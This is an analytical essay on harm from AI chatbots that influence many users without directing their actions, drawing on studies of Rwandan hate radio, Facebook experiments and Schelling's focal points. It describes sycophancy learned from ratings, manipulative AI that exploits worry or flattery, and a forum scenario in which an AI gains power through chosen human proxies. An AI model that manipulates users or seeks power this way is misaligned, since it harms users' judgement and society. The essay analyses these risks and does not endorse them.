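# Harm from AI systems that influence many users without directly controlling their actions

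## What does it mean to influence many people without controlling them?

An AI chatbot might tell a million users over a month that their suspicions about a spouse, an employer or a government are justified. Most would do nothing, some would grow surer of what they already half believed, and a few might act by leaving a marriage, confronting a manager or buying a weapon. By contrast, an organiser who recruits five people, tells each of them what to do and checks their work knows who they are and what the plan is for. The people who build and run the chatbot don't know which users will act or how, and they need not have wanted any of it to happen.

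The chatbot influences people by changing how likely they are to believe or do something, while the choice remains theirs. The organiser exercises directed control, which means they tell chosen people to do specific things, check the result, and correct or penalise them if they deviate. The million users also have low coordination, because the chatbot does not assign them roles, time their actions or put them in touch with one another. Most of them will never learn that strangers received much the same answer.

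Researchers disagree about how much harm this kind of influence can do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google, argues that systems that generate text bring a new kind of risk because they have long conversations with people that hardly anyone reviews. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments but doubts that the effect will be as strong outside them. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to make a persuasive case.

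### Why a private conversation is also a broadcast

A chatbot can act as a broadcast channel, like television, because one source reaches many people through it, even though each user has a conversation that no other user sees and two users rarely receive the same sentences. The text comes from a language model, which consists of billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. The operator, meaning the company that runs the service, uses copies of that one model for a great many users. It usually adds standing instructions on tone, forbidden subjects or how to handle contested questions, and these precede whatever the user types. If training has left the model inclined to side with people's grievances, that inclination is present in every conversation. The operator can strengthen or weaken it for all users on the same day by changing a line in the instructions.

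An AI model's influence is less uniform than a television broadcast. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on conversational AI, points out that the same model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. Answers can also vary by language. Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, declined to answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin that it answered in English. A tendency therefore reaches every user who raises the subject in the relevant language, but those users may be a small part of the audience.

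A shared source does not always make people alike, either. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly use a language model and adapt to it. The writers either converge on a single norm or each settle into their own style, depending on whether the company gives them all one shared model or each a personalised one, and on whether it lets their writing feed back into the model's later behaviour. This result comes from a mathematical model of language use, and political or personal beliefs may behave differently.

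A related model concerns opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) treats the AI system as a fixed intermediary that transforms the opinions people express to one another, and examines how the direction of its bias moves the point at which collective opinion settles. A simplified calculation makes the mechanism plain. Let everyone start with the opinion s, and let each person's current opinion x be a mixture of that starting point, with weight 1 − λ, and of what they read from others, with weight λ. Now let an AI writing assistant shift every message by a small amount b. Opinion settles where

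x = (1 − λ)s + λ(x + b), which gives x = s + λb/(1 − λ).

If people give equal weight to their starting point and to other people's messages (λ = 0.5), and the assistant shifts each message by one point, the settled opinion also moves by one point. If they give four fifths of the weight to the messages (λ = 0.8), it moves by four points, because people pass on views that the assistant has already shifted and the assistant then shifts them again. The calculation assumes that every message goes through the assistant and that the bias always points the same way. Neither assumption holds in ordinary life, so the calculation is a reason to measure small biases, but it can't be used to estimate how large their effects are.

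AI chatbots have a very large audience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's developer conference on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). At a briefing on 2 December, the company put the figure at more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is roughly one person in seven worldwide. Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* rightly warns against comparing monthly counts with a weekly one. Time spent may be the better measure of exposure. OpenAI claimed earlier in 2026 that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined. If correct,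 this would make the tendencies of one company's models matter more than the user counts suggest. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and the weekly counts may include people who only asked for a recipe.

Television and recommendation feeds (streams of posts or videos that a platform's software selects for each user) also reach very large audiences, but they differ from chatbots in other ways.

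| Feature | Television | Recommendation feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Millions of viewers, who get the same programme, often at the same moment | Up to billions of users, who each get a different selection | Over a billion users a week for the largest, who each get their own conversation |
| Personalisation | Little, mostly by region or time slot | The software chooses and orders items for the user, but other people usually made the items | The model composes the wording itself for the user |
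| Two-way exchange | None | Slight: clicks and viewing time affect the next selection | Full: the user can object, and the reply can meet the objection |
| Visibility to outsiders | High: anyone can watch and record | Partial: many posts are public, but who saw which is not | Low: as a rule, only the user and the company have the transcript |

Of these features, two-way exchange probably matters most. A television advertisement cannot respond when it fails to convince a viewer, but a chatbot can change its approach in the next reply. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a long series of conversations can influence someone in steps too small to notice. Personalisation has been the most feared feature since the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters, but the evidence for its importance is weaker. In what Simon calls probably the largest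 public study of its kind, conversation was more persuasive than static messages, while tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics added little.

Influence of this kind is hard to see, which makes every other question about it harder to answer. When a television channel slants its news, a rival can replay the programme the next morning to expose the slant. A chatbot's slant may show up only as a pattern across thousands of transcripts, each of which looks reasonable to the person reading it. Many outsiders put test questions to the model, but a short test is a poor guide to how it behaves with someone who has been talking to it for forty evenings.

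### Persuasion and manipulation

If an AI system changes someone's mind by giving good reasons, there may be nothing to object to. El-Sayed and colleagues follow a standard division of influence into three forms. Coercion uses incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. They divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

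So "persuasion" in their paper includes manipulation. Simon uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The narrower sense is more useful for judging chatbots because it distinguishes honest arguments from tricks.

Suppose a shopkeeper who suspects an employee of stealing asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot might go through the missing sums, mention that a faulty till would produce the same pattern, and suggest a way to check. This would be persuasion, even if the shopkeeper became more suspicious. Another chatbot might praise the shopkeeper's unusual insight into people and leave out the faulty till. This would be manipulation, even if everything it said about the money were true. El-Sayed and colleagues include flattery and the selective use of facts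 in their list of model features connected with harmful persuasion.

Many philosophers add that manipulation must be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman dispute this in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), because the target of a guilt trip often sees what is happening and gives in anyway. Concealment is therefore good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't define it. Real conversations also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

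Philosophers also often require that manipulation be intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on a person's decision-making, so their definition can apply to a chatbot whether or not a person or the chatbot itself intended to manipulate. This matters because much of chatbots' influence may be unintended.

### Where the influence comes from

Sometimes a person or company intends the influence. For example, an operator can instruct a model to favour a product, a party or one side of a dispute. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises, people wrote about a debated question with the help of a language model configured to favour one side. Using the model shifted both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Most studies of this kind cover single sessions or limited samples,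 so they don't show how long such a shift lasts.

Training can also produce influence that nobody asked for. Developers commonly have people compare or rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Because people tend to like agreement, this can teach the model sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users' ratings do not reliably correct the problem. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2026) that users rated conversations that could draw them towards false beliefs, or towards actions at odds with their own values, more highly than conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. A company that trained on such ratings without other checks would reward its model for these potentially harmful conversations.

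A model can have unintended influence on its users even without flattering them. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that a model trained to predict the next word drifts towards common ways of writing and reasoning, and that its users then adopt them. These ways come disproportionately from English-speaking, wealthy and socially advantaged populations, even if no engineer set out to promote them.

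In the remaining case, the system itself pursues the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) separates a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if its reward depends on what they do and it can easily change that. For example, a recommendation feed rewarded for engagement may gain by making its users' tastes more predictable. A system has intent if its behaviour comes out of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour will affect some objective. This does not require consciousness or anything like human desire. By this definition, a chatbot that flatters because raters liked flattery lacks intent, while a shopping assistant has it if it works out that a worried customer will approve a purchase sooner and then worries the customer.

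The case becomes more practical with agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools without someone approving each step. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

A transcript alone will seldom show which of these sources produced a flattering sentence, since the same words could come from an instruction, a habit learned in training or a plan. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the operator's instructions, the training records and some view of the system's reasoning. It helps a little if the developer publishes the behaviour it intends. Anthropic has published a document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, and its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, gives as one reason that readers can then distinguish intended behaviour from unintended. Lawyers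 may not always need to identify the source. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that one could look to the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does.

### What counts as harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harms from process harms. An outcome harm is a bad result of the influence, such as an injury, lost money or a broken friendship. A process harm is the manipulation itself, which on many accounts wrongs a person by bypassing their judgement, even if they end up no worse off. Honest persuasion does no process harm, but its outcomes can still be bad. For example, sound advice to count calories may help one user and injure another who is already underweight, and a chatbot with a billion users will have users of both kinds.

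To say that an AI system caused an outcome harm, one needs a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Without the chatbot that endorsed his fears, a man who bought a weapon might have bought it anyway, or a friend might have talked him into or out of it. A 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, included the same comparison in its test of whether a technique led someone to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".

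The baseline also has to include benefits, since the same chatbot may have persuaded other users to abandon a conspiracy theory or quit smoking. Different kinds of harm add up differently across people. Some grow with each person who acts, some occur only if enough people act at about the same time, and some require several people to fill different roles in one plan.

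## How does influence differ from directed control?

In directed control, someone in charge instructs a person, observes what that person does, corrects mistakes, and penalises refusal, for instance by withholding pay. An organiser might tell a recruit to hire a van by Thursday. On Thursday she checks the van, sends him back for a larger one if it is too small, and replaces him if he keeps failing. In the management textbook *Organization*, Child describes the aim of control as attaining and maintaining a predictable outcome. He adds that a system for conveying information does not guarantee that people do the work satisfactorily.

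A television advertisement lacks most of these steps. It may contain an instruction of sorts ("buy now"), but the instruction goes to everyone watching. The advertiser sees total sales but not what each viewer did, and cannot correct or fine a viewer who bought a competing product.

A chatbot can carry out more of the steps of directed control than television can. It can recommend a particular act to a particular user, and if the user comes back and describes how it went, it can suggest something else. But it receives only what the user chooses to report, and it can't make a user who has closed the app return. It can penalize a user only by expressing disapproval, which matters mostly to people who treat it as an authority.

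The operator can also get feedback by giving one version of the model to a million users and a second version to another million, then keeping whichever sells more. This lets the operator influence customers' average behavior. It might raise sales by 2% without being able to make any particular customer buy anything.

### A test for borderline cases

A source has directed control if it can choose who acts, choose when they act, and correct deviations. If it can do none of these, it has at most influence. Most cases fit one of these two descriptions.

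| Case | Chooses who acts | Chooses when | Corrects a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser with five recruits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery app that assigns orders and tracks couriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bystander directing cars in a traffic jam | Yes, among the drivers present | Yes | Partly: she can wave again but can't fine anyone |
| Television advertisement | No | Only roughly, through the time slot | No |
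| Chatbot that endorses users' grievances | No | No | Only if a user returns and reports |
| Chatbot that coaches one user through a plan every evening | No, the user came to it | Partly | Yes, from what the user reports |

The bystander example comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), where the economist Thomas Schelling explains that her directions have only the power of suggestion. Drivers follow them because a jam clears faster when everyone follows the same person, so even the drivers she holds back end up better off. She still decides which car moves and when. Directed control therefore doesn't require force or, as the delivery app shows, a human supervisor at every step.

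Influence is hardest to distinguish from directed control when a chatbot coaches one person over many evenings. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to help him take revenge on a former business partner, and each night it might use his account of the last step to adjust the plan and propose the next one. He chose the chatbot and can stop whenever he likes, but its relationship with him still comes close to directed control, whether or not anyone intended that. The same model may be holding a million other conversations that evening, but it has only influence over those users as a group, because nothing connects his plan with anything they do. We therefore have to judge whether a system has influence or directed control separately for each person and for its users as a group.

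The test does not depend on intention. A pamphleteer who calls on the public to burn a company's warehouses may want the fires, but he can't choose who sets them or when. He therefore has influence rather than directed control, although a court might hold him responsible.

### Three ways that harm depends on numbers

Whether an AI system needs to control people's actions to cause harm depends on the type of harm. Additive harm grows with each person who acts, whether or not anyone else does. Threshold harm occurs only if enough people act at about the same time. Conjunctive harm requires several people to fill different roles in one plan.

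Crime gives examples of all three. Haddock and Polsby (1994), in *Understanding Riots*, observe that theft, mugging, arson and homicide occur at a fairly steady rate in any big city. This harm is additive because each offender does damage alone. A riot has a threshold because the participants are safe from arrest only when offences come fast enough to overwhelm the police. Schelling's example of a bank robbery is conjunctive because it needs both an employee inside and a robber outside.

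Influence alone can produce additive harm. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and each becomes one in a million more likely to commit some harmful act than they would have been without it. The expected number of extra acts is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100.

If the users act independently, the actual number will usually fall between about 80 and 120. The total is therefore fairly predictable, but nobody can predict which users it will include. The chatbot could also produce the same total by making 1,000 vulnerable users each 10 percentage points more likely to act, without affecting anyone else.

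Conjunctive harm is different because everyone the plan needs must do their part. If a plan needs n named people, and each independently does their part with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. An organiser whose five recruits each comply with probability 0.9 succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the five are instead strangers who have only been influenced, and each complies with probability 0.01, the plan has a one in ten billion chance of success (0.01⁵). Doubling the influence, so that each complies with probability 0.02, makes success 32 times as likely, but the chance is still only about one in 300 million. Even if each of the five had a 50% chance of complying, the plan would succeed about 3% of the time.

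Control raises these odds partly because the organiser can notice refusals and replace the people who refuse. If she notices in time and has one substitute for each role, also with a 0.9 chance of complying, she fills each role with probability 0.99 and the whole plan succeeds 95% of the time. That is 36 percentage points higher than without substitutes, even though each recruit is no more likely to comply.

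The calculation with strangers is weak because it assumes the five people are chosen in advance. A broadcast that reaches thousands of locksmiths doesn't have to persuade any particular one. If one user in a million would willingly fill any given role, 100 million users would include about 100 candidates for each of the five roles, so a shortage of volunteers would no longer be a safeguard.

The volunteers would still have to find one another. Schelling points out that the bank employee and the robber may never team up, because either could face severe penalties for confiding in the wrong person. In the invented example, someone who approached 1,000 users at random about the plan would have about a 0.4% chance of reaching at least one of the 400 candidates for the other roles, and any of the 1,000 might call the police.

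Timing is a smaller obstacle than place. If every candidate acts on a random day of the year, there is about a one in four chance that on at least one day all five roles are filled, though possibly by people on different continents. If each candidate also picks at random among 1,000 places, the chance that all five roles are filled in the same place on the same day falls below one in a trillion. But people don't choose days and places at random, so these estimates can be badly wrong.

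### Coordination without command

A focal point is an option on which people converge without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it. Schelling introduces the idea with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each has to guess where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on without end. They can stop guessing if one place is so obvious that each is sure it's obvious to both.

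Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to meet someone in New York City without being told where or when, a majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all picked noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station. On one map of a rural area, 7 out of 8 met at the bridge.

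Having one unique option helps people coordinate a great deal. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, while the 4 who chose crossroads each went to a different one. People also choose differently when they are trying to match. When asked to pick any positive number, they tend to say 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When they have to pick the same number as everyone else, the most common answer is 1, which stands out as the smallest.

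Such convergence can replace a leader. The Scholar's Stage's *On Days of Disorder* notes that companies and armies build hierarchies to coordinate their members, but rioters don't have that option. Schelling explains that the authorities can identify a mob's leader and remove them. An incident may then coordinate the rioters instead, if it convinces each person that they will not be acting alone.

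Haddock and Polsby apply this to the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which followed the acquittals in the Rodney King beating case. For weeks, television and newspapers had presented the verdict as a likely trigger for disorder. People inclined to riot could therefore infer from the verdict what others like them would probably do, even though it gave no one instructions. They then had to guess where to gather, and major intersections and car parks were natural choices. According to Haddock and Polsby, live television coverage inadvertently showed people who had guessed wrong where the crowds were.

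Nobody at the stations chose the rioters or gave them orders, but the coverage gave them a shared time and location, which random choice almost never would. Haddock and Polsby infer this from how the riot unfolded and say only that coverage "seems to have played a key role", so the size of the effect is a guess. They also stress that someone still has to go first. The police are likely to arrest a person who breaks a window alone, so most potential rioters wait for somebody else to start, and usually no riot happens.

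A private chatbot is, in one respect, worse than television at creating focal points. Television viewers know that many others are watching the same pictures, but a chatbot user who reads that Saturday would be a good day to protest has no reason to think that strangers have read it too. This changes if people know they are all consulting the same model. Two people lost in the countryside could each ask the same chatbot where to meet, and each would expect the other to go where it suggested. Shared advice can cause threshold harms in a similar way, as when many savers withdraw their money at once.

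Focal points help less with conjunctive plans, which need several people each to do a different part. A focal point can lead a crowd to gather in a square at noon, but it is harder to see how it would get one person to bring the key and another to disable the alarm, unless the plan is already public.

### Could an AI be a rallying point?

*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts a debate about whether a very persuasive AI could acquire political power. The author's opponent argued that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people adapt to new tricks and push back. The author replies that Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler succeeded anyway. An AI could choose several human proxies, help each of them and concentrate on those who made progress. It could also wait for an opportunity, since Lenin failed for years before a war gave him one.

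This proposal describes directed control more than influence. The AI would choose the proxies, watch how they did and shift its support based on the results. The historical examples also fit directed control better, because dictators rule through parties, police and armies that carry out orders. The author suggests that modern surveillance would make it easier for future dictators to manage subordinates who pursue their own ends.

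A commenter instead imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, to which several talented people become attached. These people might improve its capabilities, win over a politician or discredit its opponents, perhaps on their own initiative. The AI would act as a Schelling point (or focal point) for people unhappy with the status quo, "rather than as a mastermind". The commenter says that many human leaders play the same part, and that five slightly above-average people with different skills could achieve a lot if they trusted one another through a shared intermediary. For example, the same person rarely has both the technical skill to work out a social media algorithm and the social skill to exploit it.

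If this is right, the AI would solve exactly the problem that makes conjunctive harm unlikely, by giving scattered people a common point to coordinate on. Game theory lends some support to the idea that a speaker can coordinate people without enforcing anything. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) considers two people who must each decide whether to claim a valuable asset. If only one claims it, that person gets the asset, worth 99 in this example, and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gets anything.

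With no convention about who should have it, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither gains by departing alone) in which each claims with probability 0.99. Someone who claims can then expect, on average,

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0,

which is no better than deferring, so conflict uses up the whole value of the asset. Now suppose that a mutual friend tosses a coin and names the first person as the owner. The second person expects the first to claim, and prefers getting nothing by deferring to losing 1 in a fight. The friend's word settles who gets the 99, although the friend can't punish anyone. Myerson extends the argument to political leaders, and even to oracles.

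His conditions are demanding, however. The players must agree about whose word counts and when it is final, since the loser would otherwise go to another arbitrator. An oracle works best if people believe that nobody may ask it the same question twice. Chatbots fit this poorly, because a disappointed user can ask again and may get a different answer, or can ask a competitor's model. The recommended action must also be one that each person would want to take if the others did. A general dislike of the status quo isn't enough, because people who share it may want opposite things.

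The scenario also requires people to become attached who are mainly young professionals with technical skills. The commenter has doubts about this because most of the people they had seen declare love for a chatbot were older, and around four fifths were women. This is one person's impression and may reflect where they looked. Better models could also change who becomes attached.

The idea of a "shared intermediary" has a more basic problem. A focal point, such as Grand Central Station, only has to be conspicuous, but an intermediary that lets five strangers trust one another has to carry information between their conversations, judge who is sincere and introduce them. A chatbot that keeps each user's conversations separate can't do this, and one that could might mistake an undercover police officer for a conspirator and introduce the officer to the others. A chatbot that decides who meets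 whom and who does what is choosing who acts, so it has moved from influence towards directed control. Agents, which have memory and tools, may be able to do this.

### Is strong enough influence the same as control?

One objection is that influence and control differ only in degree. If a source could talk anyone into anything, it would be odd to say that it merely influenced them. This objection has become more important as AI systems have improved. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than expert humans did.

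The objection is correct in the extreme case. If everyone did exactly what a message told them, the source wouldn't need to check or correct anything. It could select people by writing conditions into the message, such as "if you are a locksmith in Lyon, go to this address".

Being able to see whether people comply, and to try again when they don't, can matter more than how strongly a source influences them. Suppose a plan has 100 steps. If people carry out each step with probability 0.99 and nobody checks, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a weaker source has only a 0.9 chance of compliance but can see each failure and make up to three attempts at each step, each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and the whole plan with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed one does no damage. If some of the people who refuse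 go to the police, repeated attempts are much less attractive.

Directed control also makes it possible to choose who acts and how many. A broadcast that led 50 million of its 100 million listeners to act would be useless for a burglary that needs five people and secrecy.

Some examples of extremely strong persuasion involve the steps of control that influence lacks. In the LessWrong discussion *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, one participant concludes that the most effective form of persuasion is blackmail or bribery, backed by a convincing promise to follow through. But a blackmailer has to find out whether the victim complied and be able to punish them if they didn't. El-Sayed and colleagues would class an irresistible threat as coercion. Similarly, a commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* observes that arguments alone can't explain the cult leader Charles Manson's hold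 on his followers, which he kept through drugs and power games.

This does not make strong influence less serious. A source that pushed even one listener in a thousand into violence would control nobody, but the separate acts would add up to enormous harm.

### Secrecy, deniability and ease of stopping

Directed control is hard to keep secret, because every instruction or report is a message that someone may intercept. Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) summarises Jacob Shapiro's argument that terrorist organisations face a pervasive trade-off between secrecy and control in the field, and that secrecy normally hampers them too much for them to operate effectively. Shapiro treats the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an exception, because terrorists no longer have the security that al-Qaeda then had in Afghanistan.

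Influence largely avoids this trade-off because there may be no plan to intercept. Any user can save a conversation with a chatbot, so what the chatbot writes is not especially secret. But it is hard to connect that conversation with something the user did three weeks later.

Influence is also easier to deny than directed control. Haddock and Polsby retell the journalist Bill Buford's account of English football supporters in Turin, who marched in an oddly stilted formation while chanting their team's name. This assured each of them that enough others were ready to fight, but gave the Italian police nothing they could plausibly charge as incitement. An operator that wanted to inflame its users could likewise blame an accident of training, and an operator that had made an honest mistake would say the same. Written instructions to the model could expose the operator that acted deliberately,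 if investigators obtained them.

The police can stop a directed group by arresting the organiser, which leaves the recruits without instructions. Reacting quickly also helps. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2024) models people who each get a chance to act at a random time, facing an authority that can punish them at some cost to itself. If the authority reacts quickly enough, the only equilibrium is one in which people don't coordinate, however small the authority's budget. This result concerns people who need one another. Someone who commits an additive harm needs no partners, so the police can't deter them by breaking up a group.

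Leaderless crowds are hard to stop once they form. According to Haddock and Polsby, a city can't afford enough police for its worst day, and if officers concentrate on a few places, the rioters move elsewhere. Sardinian police put down a football riot in 1990 by surrounding one group after another and beating them, but Haddock and Polsby don't recommend this method.

A chatbot's influence is easier to stop at the source, because the operator can alter or withdraw the model for everyone at once. This does not undo what users already believe or affect copies that other people run on their own computers. The operator also has to notice the harm first. If 100 extra acts were spread among 100 million users, the police in most towns would see none, and those who saw one would have little reason to ask which chatbot the culprit had used.

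## What do radio and recommendation feeds show?

People choose which stations they listen to and which accounts they follow, so someone who commits violence after listening to a station that promotes it may have chosen that station because he was already violent. To measure a source's effect, researchers need to compare otherwise similar people, only some of whom could receive it. The best studies of radio and social media make this comparison by using chance differences in geography or by randomly assigning people to groups.

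### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines), which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, was the most popular radio station in the country. It called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them, and an international tribunal later convicted its founders. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

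His method relies on Rwanda's hills, which can keep a radio signal from reaching a village. He entered the positions of RTLM's two transmitters into software that radio engineers use and calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages had a usable signal. He then compared villages within the same commune (a small administrative district), adjusting for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. He did this because the founders may have put the transmitters where hatred of Tutsis was already strong, and because villages on high ground get better reception and may differ in other ways. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on which hills happen to stand between the transmitter and the village, and were unrelated to the other village characteristics he could check.

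He measured violence by counting the people prosecuted in the local courts that Rwanda set up after the genocide. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised attacks, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for less organised violence by ordinary civilians. His estimates imply that a village with full coverage had 62–69% more prosecutions than one with none. Most villages had poor reception, so nationally he attributes only about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the far less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so access to radio alone doesn't explain the result.

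Much of the effect on militias came through neighbouring villages. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 22,000 militia perpetrators to RTLM, 6,000 of them to reception in the village where the violence took place and 16,000 to reception in other villages within 10 kilometres. He found no such spillover at greater distances, or for violence by ordinary civilians. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over some local leaders and violent young men, who then went to nearby villages and recruited others in person.

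There are also signs of a threshold. Militia violence hardly rose with radio coverage until the signal reached a large share of a village, then rose sharply. This would make sense if people join an attack only when enough others do, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

The figure of 51,000 counts perpetrators, not deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the broadcasts would have caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. His calculation also leaves out other ways the organisers might have spread their message without the station.

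### Disputes over the Rwandan estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier disputed a much stronger claim, common among journalists and diplomats, that radio drove the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, he points out that killing took place in many areas that the signal probably didn't reach. Most of the killing was over by early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random from 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether radio had led them to take part, 85% said it had not, and nobody in the survey named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

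Straus's evidence is roughly compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10%. In his study, 15% of prisoners said radio led them to take part, though prisoners have reasons to misreport their motives, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Through in-person recruitment, broadcasts could also affect villages that couldn't receive them. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real impact". The perpetrators who blamed radio were more likely to have led the killing, but he can't tell whether the station made them more violent or the most violent men chose to listen.

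Straus also argues that the broadcasts mattered only because a wider campaign of violence was under way. According to a post on the political science site Good Authority, Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove this. Every village he compared was in a country at war whose government was organising a genocide, so his results don't show what the same broadcasts would do in peacetime.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, the signal reached only a tenth of the median village, and about 20% of the population had reception, but 34% of households owned a radio. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields and listened together in public places, and Danning gives reasons to think Rwandans did the same. One militia member spent his mornings listening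 to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours what he had heard. If many people did this, villages with good and bad reception may have heard much the same messages.

Danning then tested whether a village's radio reception helps predict its violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to rank the rest, and repeated this with many random divisions of the data. The model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without them. Danning disclosed that he wrote the article as an employee of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, a free-speech organisation.

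Neither objection refutes the estimate. If people in villages with bad reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would tend to understate the effect of listening, unless the mismatch between reception and listening was related to violence. A real cause can add almost nothing to a prediction when other causes account for most of the variation. But Danning's result does show that reception explains very little of the difference in violence between villages. The estimated effect on violence by ordinary civilians, which accounts for more than half of the 51,000, is also statistically weak. Ten per cent is therefore a plausible estimate with a wide margin of error.

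The 10% estimate also mixes influence with direction, so we can't say how much violence influence alone would have caused. RTLM sometimes named people and explained where to find them, and it broadcast the number plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. Straus notes that the tribunal's judgment lists only about ten broadcasts that attacks followed, mostly around the capital. In those cases, the station chose the victim and roughly the time, but not who would act. It couldn't check what its listeners did, but militias could, and they and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign. Danning suggests that militia members may have gone to neighbouring villages to hunt for people named on air. Because the courts prosecuted crimes where they happened, this would look like a spillover even if nobody in those villages had been persuaded.

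### A message to 61 million people

The largest experiment on online influence tested a much milder message, a reminder to vote. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users the reminder with an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 others saw the reminder without the faces, and a similar number saw no reminder. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) matched about six million of these users to public voting records, because people often claim to have voted when they haven't.

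The reminder with faces raised turnout slightly, while the version without them had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder with faces produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends of recipients, mostly close friends. That is roughly one extra vote for every 180 recipients, a change that no individual user or local official would have noticed.

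The effect on friends is less certain because it adds up very small differences across a huge number of friendships. Voting is also easy and socially approved, and the message openly encouraged it. The experiment therefore can't show how many people a similar message would lead to make a sacrifice or break the law.

### Changing what a feed shows

A recommendation feed is an AI system that predicts which posts a user will respond to and puts those near the top. It usually influences people without prompting them to do anything. Researchers can test its effect by showing some users posts in a different order.

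During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but after three months their political attitudes and polarisation had not detectably changed.

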